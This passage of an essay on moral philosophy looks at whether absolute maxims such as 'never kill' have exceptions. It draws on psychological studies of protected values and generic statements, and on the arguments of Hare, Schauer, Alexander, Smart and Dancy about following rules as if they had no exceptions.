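Someone who says "never kill" may have considered killing in self-defence and condemned it, or may not have thought about it. Psychologists have tried to tell these two cases apart by asking people for absolute judgements and then asking about exceptions.

### Saying "never"

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, studied values that people say they would not give up for any benefit. In their first experiment they interviewed 50 students about 13 acts, such as dumping rubbish in a river and removing dying patients' organs without consent. The students said whether each act would be acceptable if the benefits were great enough, and 57 per cent of their answers were that it never would be.

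The interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that would make these acts acceptable. They could do this for about half of their absolute answers, but they usually kept an answer even after thinking of a counterexample. Only about 10 per cent of all absolute answers changed.

Keeping the answer is not necessarily irrational, since a student might imagine a benefit that would justify poisoning a river but think that no such case will ever arise. In the second experiment, a new group of 50 people could say so. The experiment also added acts closer to the commandment, including dropping an atom bomb and executing minors. In 38 per cent of cases, people said they could not imagine any situation in which the act was acceptable. In 28 per cent, they called it unacceptable as a general rule but said we should make exceptions when we are sure enough. They said the exceptions were merely imaginary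 in only 7 per cent of cases, and that real exceptions existed but were too hard to recognise in only 9 per cent. So most of those who said "never" seem to have meant it, at least at the time.

In a later experiment, Baron and Leshner asked some people for exceptions to only half of the rules they had judged. Absolute answers about those rules fell from 48 to 34 per cent, while answers about the other rules hardly changed. People apparently didn't infer from one rule's exceptions that the next rule might have some too. Across the whole experiment, someone thought of an exception and dropped the absolute answer in 17 cases, and thought of one but kept the answer in 16. Some of those who changed their answers may only have been giving the answer they thought the experimenter wanted.

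The form of the question also affects whether people keep to an absolute answer. Poliquin, in *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making*, asked 76 adults about five acts. Of these adults, 41 per cent could not imagine any case in which dropping a nuclear bomb on civilians was acceptable. The participants then considered trade-offs, such as foreign civilians' lives against those of their own country's soldiers. When they only had to accept or reject an offer, they abandoned 17 per cent of their absolute answers. When they had to name the terms they would accept, and the instructions reminded them that they could say "never", they abandoned only 3 per cent.

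### Conflicts and small risks

The father whose daughter is at gunpoint can't obey both of his absolute duties. Baron and Leshner's fifth experiment tested a milder conflict by asking 52 people to imagine being president of the United States and having to cut one of two programmes, such as famine relief in Africa and the enforcement of civil rights laws. Many people had said that cuts to such programmes were unacceptable. But when two protected programmes conflicted, in about two thirds of cases people saw nothing immoral in cutting either one to save the other. They said that both cuts would be wrong, which would make the choice a moral dilemma in the philosopher's sense, in only 7 per cent of cases.

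People also said that "choices like this can always be avoided" in 23 per cent of these conflicts, about twice as often as when neither value was protected. This belief is convenient for people with several absolute rules, because it spares them from ranking the rules. Still, the experiment used a rather loose test for whether a value was protected, and deciding whether to trim a budget is very different from deciding whether to shoot a stranger.

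In the sixth experiment, which was about risk, forty-nine people played an official deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. In one version, the wheat might halve child malnutrition in the world's poorest countries, but might also kill one in a million people who ate it. Some people held absolute views, saying they would accept such a wheat only if there was no harm, or not even then. But they approved it 43 per cent of the time when the benefit was certain and the chance of the harm was one in ten million, and about 8 per cent of the time when the chance of the harm was one in ten. People without absolute views approved it more often in both cases (86 and 34 per cent), but they responded to the risk in the same way.

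An absolutist can set a limit on risk, as the marksman did with the two skiers, so accepting a tiny risk doesn't prove that someone has no absolute rule. These people had just said that they would accept no harm at all, and few seem to have worked out what this would commit them to, though perhaps they treated one in ten million as zero. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". This description fits the experiment on risk better than the first one, in which most people could think of an exception and still didn't change their answer.

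### The same rule in different settings

How much a rule influences people also depends on what they are paying attention to. Bartels (2008), in *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, gave 71 students 14 dilemmas. In one, villagers are hiding in a cellar from soldiers who will kill them all, and a baby begins to cry. Students had to say whether they would smother the baby to save the others. Some read a plain version with six people in danger besides the baby, some read a version that also described the baby struggling desperately for breath, and others read one in which 20 people were in danger.

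Bartels scored the answers from 0 (refusing) to 1 (making the sacrifice). The average across all the dilemmas was 0.45 for the plain versions, 0.37 for the vivid ones and 0.54 when more people were in danger. Most moral theories allow the number of lives to matter, but it is hard to see how describing a baby's struggle for breath could change what anyone ought to do, since the baby would struggle in the plain version too. Students who agreed more strongly with principles against harming people were less willing to make the sacrifice, so their rules had some influence as well.

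In another of Bartels's studies, 600 children will die in an epidemic unless an official orders a vaccination that will kill 480 of them. Each participant judged either an official who ordered it or one who refused because she didn't want to kill any children. On a scale from 1 (strong disapproval) to 8 (strong approval), those with a protected value on this issue rated ordering the vaccination 2.2 on average and refusing 3.6. About two months later, 32 of the 48 participants judged the two decisions side by side. Those with a protected value now rated ordering the vaccination 5.2 and refusing 3.6.

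Participants had known the first time that all 600 children would die without the vaccine, so new information about the stakes can't explain why their approval rose. Seeing the two decisions together made it harder to ignore the 120 extra deaths. The experiment can't settle whether this improved their judgment. A utilitarian will say that it did. Someone who thinks that killing is worse than letting die can say that the comparison drew attention to the totals and away from what the official would be doing to the 480.

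Bartels also reports a study by Shaun Nichols and Ron Mallon, who asked separately whether an act broke a moral rule and whether it was wrong, all things considered. The act was pushing a fat man to his death to stop the release of a virus that would kill billions of people. Of the participants, 68 per cent said that the push broke a moral rule, but only 24 per cent said that it was wrong, all things considered. So at least 44 per cent thought that it broke a rule but was not wrong. Ross would expect this of people who think that a duty can be outweighed. But the participants might instead have thought that the rule gave no reason against pushing in such an emergency, just as a driver rushing someone to hospital at night on empty roads might think that a red light gives no reason to stop.

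### "All ducks lay eggs"

People also accept universal claims about non-moral matters despite knowing the exceptions. The generic statement "ducks lay eggs" is true even though the universal statement "all ducks lay eggs" is false. Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg (2011), in *Do all ducks lay eggs?*, asked 56 adults to say yes or no to statements of both kinds. They accepted 78 per cent of false universal statements like "all tigers have stripes", where every normal member of the kind has the feature, and 51 per cent of those like "all lions have manes", where only one sex has it. But they accepted only 13 per cent of those like "all cars have radios", although they mostly accepted "cars have radios". People seem to make the mistake mainly with features they think come from the nature of the thing.

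Ignorance explains only some of this. In a later experiment, 40 people also judged statements like "male ducks lay eggs". When these came after the "all" statements, people accepted the false "all" statement and then showed that they knew the exception on 40 per cent of trials. When these came first, people rejected "male ducks lay eggs" and then still accepted the "all" statement on 19 per cent of trials.

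Leslie and colleagues think that generics are the mind's default way of generalising, and that people asked about all ducks often answer an easier question about ducks in general. *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium* (Lerner and Leslie 2013) describes an experiment with four-year-olds that fits this explanation. The children looked at a picture of eight invented animals called gorps, two of which had no curls. They said that "all gorps" had curly hair 51 per cent of the time, but that "all of these gorps" did only 21 per cent of the time. So they mostly understood "all", and they could see the exceptions. The explanation also fits a common memory error, in which people who have to remember a statement such as "all bees have five eyes" tend to recall it without the "all" (Sutherland, Cimpian and colleagues 2015).

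The linguist Dimitra Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and colleagues, in *A New Look at the ‘Generic Overgeneralisation’ Effect*, reply that most of these answers may not be mistakes. People often use "all" loosely, as when someone who is wearing clothes says he left all his clothes behind. They may also take "all ducks" to mean all kinds of duck, or all the ducks that could lay eggs, just as "everyone got a rash" can mean everyone at a particular dinner. Inattention also seems unlikely to explain an error rate of 78 per cent, since the questions were very simple and had no time limit.

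Leslie and colleagues had tried to exclude some of these readings. When they first told people how many ducks there are in the world, so that they would think of every single duck, acceptance of statements like "all ducks lay eggs" fell from 51 to 30 per cent. When they asked people to paraphrase the statements, hardly anyone mentioned kinds of duck or only the females. Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and colleagues rightly answer that people can't always report how they understood a sentence. The drop in acceptance suggests that loose or restricted readings explain some of the answers, but it is unclear how much of the rest is error.

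### Trusting the principle or the case

Lerner and Leslie apply these findings to a choice that every counterexample presents. A woman finds "killing is always wrong" very plausible, but she also thinks that it is permissible to kill a murderous intruder when nothing else will stop him. She has to give up one of these beliefs. Some philosophers would let her keep the principle, because it is self-evident or because she is more confident of it. Peter Singer once suggested that particular moral judgements might all derive from discarded religions and "warped views of sex", in which case we should start again from axioms. Lerner and Leslie argue that it is the principle she should distrust:

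1. People often accept a false "all" statement because the matching generic is true, at least when the feature seems to come from the nature of the kind.
2. Wrongness seems to come from the nature of killing in this way.
3. So if "killing is wrong" is true as a generic, people will tend to find "killing is always wrong" plausible whether or not it is true.
4. Someone who learns that a belief came from a process that regularly produces false beliefs, and who has no independent support for it, is not justified in keeping it.
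5. So the plausibility of "killing is always wrong" is no reason to prefer it to a judgement about a clear exception.

Lerner and Leslie did not test the effect on moral statements. They support the second step mainly with examples. "Because it is an act of lying" sounds like a good explanation of why an act is wrong, much as "because it is a tiger" is a good explanation of why an animal has stripes. "Because it is an act of grading papers" is a poorer explanation of why something is boring. They acknowledge that a full investigation would need experiments on many such statements.

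Jay Van Bavel and colleagues asked people to judge acts such as carrying a concealed knife, either morally or in practical terms. People who had judged an act morally were more likely to say that everyone or nobody should do it, without exception. A direct test of how people treat exceptions would need participants who say that all killings are wrong, but also that the woman does nothing wrong when she kills the intruder. The closest evidence is the 16 cases in which Baron and Leshner's participants kept an absolute answer after finding an exception to it, but that experiment didn't compare "always" with a generic statement.

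If Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and colleagues are right about the ducks, the first step is in doubt, because people who accept "all ducks lay eggs" may not believe anything false. But this would hardly help defenders of the strict principle. If people use "always" as loosely as "all", those who agree that killing is always wrong may mean only that it nearly always is, and their agreement would not be evidence that the rule has no exceptions.

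Lerner and Leslie argue that philosophers may also confuse "killing is wrong" with "killing is always wrong". They say the error doesn't come from misunderstanding "all", so training in logic may not prevent it, and that intelligent people are just as prone to many other biases. Time to reflect helps only if people spend it looking for counterexamples and take seriously the ones they find, since merely repeating a principle can make it seem truer. This seems right, but if someone has looked hard for exceptions to "it is wrong to torture babies just for fun" and found none, all the cases she considered give her confidence independent support.

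A cleverer objection is that the fourth step is itself a plausible universal principle, so by Lerner and Leslie's own argument we should distrust it. They reply that they accept it because it gives the right verdict in many particular cases and they know of no counterexamples. This is consistent, since they argued only that sounding right doesn't justify a universal principle, not that nothing can.

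For the same reason, Lerner and Leslie's argument has little force against absolutists who defend their view on other grounds. Finnis argues that human lives have no common measure, and we have to assess that argument on its merits. But Lerner and Leslie's argument does apply to Ross, who thought it self-evident that harming people is always prima facie wrong. "There is always a reason against killing" is also a universal generalisation, and it too might seem obvious only because the matching generic is true. Ross's principle has fewer apparent counterexamples than the commandment, but its defenders should rely on cases, such as the compunction people feel about breaking a promise for good reason, rather than on its self-evidence.

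Lerner and Leslie think we should sometimes keep a principle and reject our judgement about a counterexample. Peter Singer argued that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do so. It seems to follow that people shouldn't buy luxury cars when the money could protect poor people from disease. Most buyers feel sure that they did nothing wrong. Lerner and Leslie would reject this judgement in favour of Singer's principle, provided that our judgements about other cases support the principle well and that something unreliable, such as selfishness, explains the judgement about the car.

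We can apply the second condition to self-defence. Selfishness might explain why people approve of killing to save their own lives, but not why they approve of a passer-by who kills a man to save a child. The condition is harder to apply to the footbridge case, where the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues attribute people's refusal to push the fat man to an emotional reaction against harming someone at close quarters. If that is the whole explanation, a consequentialist has some reason to discount the refusal. But an emotional reaction can also be a response to something that matters, such as using a man's body without his consent, so we need to know what people are reacting to.

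### How much does agreement count?

If we should rely on cases, it is useful to know whether people agree about them. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues collected answers to three trolley dilemmas from 70,000 people for *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020). In every country, people found the sacrifice most acceptable at the switch, less acceptable when the track loops back, and least acceptable on the footbridge. How acceptable they found each sacrifice varied considerably between countries.

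Because the order was the same everywhere, Awad and colleagues think that basic features of human thinking explain it better than cultural norms. This counts against the suspicion that the difference between the switch and the footbridge is a local prejudice. It doesn't prove that the difference matters morally, because people everywhere could share a bias, just as they share optical illusions. The variation between countries has more than one possible explanation. Awad and colleagues suggest that rejecting a sacrifice may be a valuable signal to other people, and someone who refuses to push may look like a safer friend. If that is why some people refuse, their answers are weaker evidence about whether pushing is wrong.

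Philosophers show a similar pattern. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 63 per cent of the philosophers who answered would turn the trolley and 13 per cent would not. On the footbridge, 22 per cent would push the man and 56 per cent would not. More than half favoured generalism about moral principles, while about a third favoured particularism. Philosophers have at least heard the arguments, which is a reason to give their opinions some weight. But they have also learned the same cases from the same articles, so their matching answers are not fully independent. Lerner and Leslie cite evidence that even philosophers' verdicts change with the order in which they read the cases.

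A survey could establish that turning the trolley is permissible only if we assumed that people are usually right about such things, and surveying more people can't justify that assumption. Surveys are better evidence about what people mean. If nearly everyone who repeats "thou shalt not kill" also approves of killing the intruder, they probably don't mean it as a claim about every killing, and self-defence is a counterexample only to the literal wording. Experiments can also show that a judgement depends on something irrelevant, as Bartels's did with vivid descriptions. Such a result is a reason to trust the judgement less, but the act it condemns may still be wrong.

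### Imagining oneself in another's place

Another question about the Golden Rule is whether following it makes people behave better. In 2003 the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues tested one part of it, imagining oneself in the other person's place. They let people assign themselves and a stranger to two tasks, one of which offered the chance to win raffle tickets. Asking people to do this exercise before they chose did little to make their choices fairer. In a second experiment, people started with a better arrangement than the stranger's and could exchange it for an equal one. The same exercise made them much more likely to make the exchange.

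The difference makes sense because when both people want the same raffle tickets and neither has them yet, a person who imagines the stranger's position mainly finds that the stranger wants them too, which she already knew. When she already has the advantage, she has to think about what it is like to be without it. The result supports McCullough's doubts about how well the rule works in practice, but it doesn't refute Gensler's version, which requires consistency and doesn't predict behaviour. Batson's instructions also covered only the second of Gensler's four steps. The third would have required people to ask whether they were willing for the stranger to take the better task in the same way.

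## Should people follow the maxims as if they had no exceptions?

A maxim that fails as a standard of right and wrong can still be a good guide for making decisions. A woman who hears someone in her kitchen at three in the morning is frightened and has only a few seconds to choose. Even if she accepts that killing is sometimes permissible, perhaps she would do best to follow "never kill" as if it had no exceptions.

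### Why people misjudge exceptions

Smart (1956) argues in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* that even utilitarians should usually follow common moral rules instead of calculating consequences. Often there is no time to calculate, as when a man sees someone drowning and should dive in at once. The rescue would be a mistake if the river were near Berchtesgaden in 1938 and the drowning man turned out to be Hitler. Smart would still praise the rescuer, because the next person he saves might be Churchill.

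People also judge in their own favour. Smart gives the example of an unhappily married man thinking about divorce, who will probably exaggerate his own misery and underestimate the harm to his children. Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, says that people under stress "cook" their moral thinking, for instance by persuading themselves that a convenient lie does a lot of good and hardly any harm. The men in the lifeboat decided that somebody had to die and that it should be the boy rather than one of them.

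A rule gives some protection because people can commit to it before their own interests are at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to publicly resolving to give up smoking, which seems to help by making it harder to think that one more cigarette won't matter.

Real exceptions are rare, which is a problem even for a fair-minded person with time to think. Suppose that on 10,000 nights, householders with guns meet an unexpected figure in the dark. On 100 of these nights the figure is a killer who will murder the householder unless shot first. On the other 9,900 it is someone harmless, such as a drunk neighbour or a son home early from university. The householders are fairly good judges, recognising 90 of the 100 killers and mistaking only 5 per cent of the harmless people, or 495, for killers. They therefore think they are facing a killer on 585 nights, and are wrong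 on about 85 per cent of them.

The table compares three policies, counting every shot as fatal and leaving out the killers' deaths. Under the third policy, the householders shoot only at someone visibly attacking them, so they are too slow to stop 40 of the killers, but they shoot only 10 harmless people.

| Policy | Householders murdered | Harmless people shot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never shoot | 100 | 0 | 100 |
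| Shoot whenever there seems to be a killer | 10 | 495 | 505 |
| Shoot only at a visible attacker | 40 | 10 | 50 |

Householders who shoot whenever they think they have found an exception cause about five times as many deaths as those who never shoot. The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If the householders mistook fewer than 90 of the 9,900 harmless people for killers, shooting would be better than never shooting. But the example illustrates the legal philosopher Larry Alexander's point in *The Gap* (1991) that it can be right to leave a genuine exception out of a rule because people would apply the exception wrongly too often.

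But the third policy is the best, so in this case the argument supports a rule with one narrow exception that frightened people can recognise, not "never kill". Under that rule, the woman whose attacker is coming at her with a knife may still shoot.

### Hare's two levels

Hare built a theory of moral thinking around this kind of reasoning. At the *intuitive* level, people follow fairly simple principles they learned growing up, and feel guilty when they break them. At the *critical* level, they imagine themselves in the position of each person affected, as in the debtor argument, and look for the judgement that is best for all of them together.

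Hare describes an "archangel", who has unlimited knowledge and no human weaknesses and would need only critical thinking. He also describes a "prole" (a term from Orwell), who is incapable of critical thinking and would have to get all his principles from other people. Everyone is a mixture of the two. People need critical thinking to resolve conflicts between principles and to choose which principles to teach. The best set is the one that brings people's actions closest to what an archangel would do.

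This makes most philosophical counterexamples irrelevant to the choice. Hare compares moral principles to the rule of always wearing a seat belt. Suppose a belt reduces the risk of injury in 95 per cent of severe collisions and increases it in the other 5 per cent, perhaps because the car catches fire. A driver can't know which kind of collision she will have, so she should always wear the belt. Similarly, Hare thinks we should judge a principle by the situations people are likely to meet, not by those a novelist or philosopher can invent.

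Hare wants people to treat these principles as more than rules of thumb, which an engineer, for example, can ignore without guilt. He imagines smuggling a young woman out of East Germany in his luggage. When the guards ask what is in the trunk, he is certain he ought to lie, but he feels guilty about lying and thinks he would be a worse man if he felt no guilt. The guilt is useful because it makes him less likely to lie when he shouldn't.

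Hare explains our horror at killing the innocent in the same way. In Bernard Williams's example, someone can save nineteen innocent men by shooting a twentieth. Hare says that decent people would do this only with the greatest repugnance, because they have rightly learned to condemn such killings, but that their repugnance doesn't prove the act wrong. This is true, but as in the footbridge case, the feeling may also be a response to something that matters, such as the man's claim not to be killed. One can accept Hare's two levels without his utilitarianism, and instead choose the rules that best lead people to respect one another's claims.

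Hare thinks philosophy can't settle when to switch between intuitive and critical thinking, since that depends on how far each person can trust their own abilities. But people who overrate their judgement will also overrate their ability to tell when to rely on it. The best remedy is to do the critical thinking beforehand, at a calm moment. For example, a householder can decide when she would shoot an intruder, and whether to keep a gun at all.

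### Predictability and trust

People also need to know what others will do. Hooker (2000), in *Moral Particularism: Wrong and Bad*, imagines two farmers, Patty and Gerry, who each offer you the same deal. If you help bring in the farmer's crop now, the farmer will help with yours next month. Without that help you will go bankrupt. You can't enforce the promise, and you know nothing about either farmer except that both live by their moral beliefs.

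Gerry, a generalist like Ross, thinks that an honest, freely made promise always counts for something, though he would break it if a family member were in serious danger. Patty, a particularist, thinks that any fact could turn out to matter, and that her promise might give her no reason to help when the time comes. Hooker concludes that you should choose Gerry. The same argument applies to killing. If someone has harmed nobody, threatened nobody and not asked to die, a particularist need not think that this gives any reason not to kill him. Hooker doubts that anyone would feel safe among people who lived by that view.

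Jonathan Dancy replies that people can decide case by case and still be predictable. Hooker admits that his own particularist friends are perfectly reliable, but suspects that they don't live by their theory. They could answer that they do, and that someone with good judgement nearly always sees that a promise matters. This seems a fair answer from a friend whose judgement one has observed for years, but it is less reassuring from a stranger, and the prohibition on killing has to protect people from strangers.

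Trust doesn't make a rule true, though. It is a better argument for being firm about a rule than for believing that the rule has no exceptions. Hooker says that the most trustworthy farmer would be an absolutist, who would bring in your crop even if his child were dying, but Hooker thinks absolutism is too implausible for this to justify accepting it. He uses trust only to choose between views that are otherwise equally plausible.

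### Rules that hold where their purpose does not

A restaurant that bans dogs presumably wants to spare its customers a nuisance. But the ban also excludes well-behaved guide dogs, which aren't a nuisance, and fails to exclude other animals that would be, such as bears. In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues that most rules fit their purposes imperfectly. Someone who sets a rule aside whenever it doesn't serve its purpose is treating it as a rough summary of that purpose, not following it as a rule. A generalisation becomes a rule when people treat it as "entrenched", meaning that they take it as a reason to act even in the cases it fits badly. For example, a minimum driving age of sixteen applies even to a very careful fifteen-year-old.

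Schauer contrasts this with "rule-sensitive particularism", in which a person judges each case on its merits but also weighs the value of having the rule. A waiter who thought like this might admit the guide dog after considering whether doing so would encourage other customers to bring their pets. But he would still be deciding for himself how much the rule mattered, and a rule is sometimes meant to take that decision away from him.

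A person can have moral reasons to adopt a rule that forbids more than morality does. Schauer imagines someone who believes that all torture is wrong except the torture of torturers. She might still support a ban on all torture, because it would make people less likely to torture anyone else. Similarly, someone who thinks it permissible to kill one innocent person to save millions might want soldiers to learn never to kill an innocent person. Schauer's account covers only rules that have a further justification, not the ultimate principles of morality, so it can support "never kill the innocent" as a policy but not as an ultimate principle.

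In his reply to Schauer, Alexander describes a gap between what we have reason to do and what we have reason to make our rules require. Janik, who can save millions only by killing one bystander, is an example. There may be excellent reasons to enforce a rule that makes no exception for him, since far more people will wrongly believe they are in his position than will ever be in it. But if Janik is right about his situation, he still has most reason to break the rule. Alexander accepts the strange consequence that it might be right to punish him for doing what he ought to do.

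Schauer proposes giving rules only "presumptive" force. People follow the rule unless a quick look, which he calls a "peek", reveals a very strong reason against it. This would help Janik, whose reason is hard to miss. But Alexander shows that it only narrows the gap. Suppose the presumption adds ten units of weight in favour of obeying, and the reasons for breaking the rule outweigh those for keeping it by six, even after counting the damage to the rule. People who apply the presumption will then obey the rule, although they have stronger reasons to break it.

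The gap seems to be real, and people may have to accept it. The English authorities did so when the court convicted Dudley and Stephens of murder and the Crown then reduced their sentence. The danger of such mercy is that others will come to expect it. *The Deceptive Nature of Rules* argues that rules work best when people understand them as settling every case they cover, which is "not quite true". Parents can teach rules this way without lying to their children, because "Don't kill" is an order and so can't be a lie, and they can discuss the exceptions when the child is older.

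### Smart's charge of rule worship

Smart objects to people obeying a rule when they know that breaking it would do more good. Suppose following a rule gives the best results in 99 per cent of cases, and someone has worked out, correctly and impartially, that her case is an exception. If she obeys the rule anyway and causes avoidable misery, Smart calls this "superstitious rule-worship".

He compares her to a sailor with an almanac that gives his position correctly 99 times out of 100. The sailor should rely on it if he has no time for the long calculation that would always be right. But if he has done the calculation and found that the almanac is wrong, steering by it would be absurd.

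One reply is that people are hardly ever in the sailor's position. Smart himself says that a sailor who is likely to miscalculate may do better to trust the almanac. The householders who shot 495 harmless people also thought they had found an exception. A householder who knows their record has good reason not to shoot even if she feels sure. If she holds back for that reason, she is treating her feeling of certainty as weak evidence, not worshipping a rule.

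Anyone who replies this way concedes Smart's main point, however, because the reply gives no reason to obey a rule when one really does know better. An appeal to trust doesn't give a reason either if nobody will find out. Smart imagines promising a friend who is dying on a desert island that he will give the friend's fortune to a jockey club, and later deciding that a hospital could use it better. No one else knows about the promise, so breaking it can't weaken people's trust in promises. Smart thinks he ought to give the money to the hospital, although he expects that in practice he would keep his word. He also thinks it would be rational for others to condemn him if they found out that he had broken it.

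In *Utilitarianism For and Against*, Smart suspects some non-utilitarians of rule worship. The best reply is one Ross would make, that a promise counts for something even if nobody else knows about it. A surgeon who refuses to kill a patient for his organs may be thinking of the patient, who has said no, rather than of any rule. But Smart's accusation would be fair if someone let a child be stabbed when only killing the attacker would have stopped him, and the only reason they could give was that the rule forbids killing.

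Following rules as if they had no exceptions may also be a common habit. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, found that between 55 and 70 per cent of participants obeyed an arbitrary rule even though obeying left them worse off, they were alone and anonymous, and breaking it would have hurt nobody. This willingness to obey makes firm rules easier to establish, but it could also lead people to follow bad ones.

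### Do rules help people see, or stop them looking?

Particularists think that relying on rules also has drawbacks. Dancy calls moral principles "at best crutches", which a morally sensitive person wouldn't need and which can lead people into error. He describes someone who can't bring himself to make the obviously right decision because he can't see how to reconcile it with an earlier one. A firm rule makes such mistakes harder to correct. Kant's householder, for example, would tell the murderer where his friend was hiding, and no fact about the friend could change his mind.

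Dancy accepts that people make exceptions in their own favour, but thinks the cure is to look again, as hard as one can, at the reasons in the case. This is good advice for someone who has made an honest mistake, but much less promising for the unhappy husband, who will probably exaggerate his misery the second time too. Evidence from other fields also favours rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions research in which simple rules often did better than expert judgement. But it is uncertain how far the comparison extends to ethics, because researchers can check a prediction against what happens but have no agreed way to check a moral verdict.

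Even if maxims are crutches, as Dancy says, they are useful to people who need support. Dancy is describing what a very good judge would need, and most people who are thinking about killing someone are frightened, angry or desperate. It would be unwise to rely on their sensitivity to the details of the case.

### The two maxims compared

The usual argument for a firm rule against killing, that death can't be undone, isn't quite enough, since the householder's death can't be undone either if she wrongly holds her fire. But people who might be killed by mistake vastly outnumber people whom only a killing could save, so mistaken killings are the greater danger unless people are very good at telling the cases apart. The rule is also easy to apply, because a person usually knows whether she is about to kill someone and can nearly always obey by doing nothing.

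Even the strictest sensible version of the prohibition on killing would allow necessary defence against a visible attack, because that exception is fairly common and fairly easy to recognise. The exception for killing to save millions is neither common nor easy to recognise, and a person who never considers it will almost certainly lose nothing.

The Golden Rule is different. A host who likes broccoli could follow the literal version mechanically, but he would then serve broccoli to everyone. Gensler's version requires him to imagine each person's situation afresh, so he can make a firm habit of asking the question but can't settle the answer in advance. His mistakes also usually do less harm. A guest who dislikes her dinner can say so, and the host will know better next time.

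In Hare's scheme, the prohibition on killing belongs mainly to the intuitive level and the Golden Rule to the critical level, where people decide which rules to have by imagining themselves in every position. The Golden Rule can be dangerous without a firm rule against killing. Suppose a nurse imagines being a paralysed patient who can't speak, and feels certain that she would want to die. If she has imagined his situation but not his wishes, she may kill a man who wants to live. If she also follows a rule never to kill a patient without his consent, he will survive her mistake.
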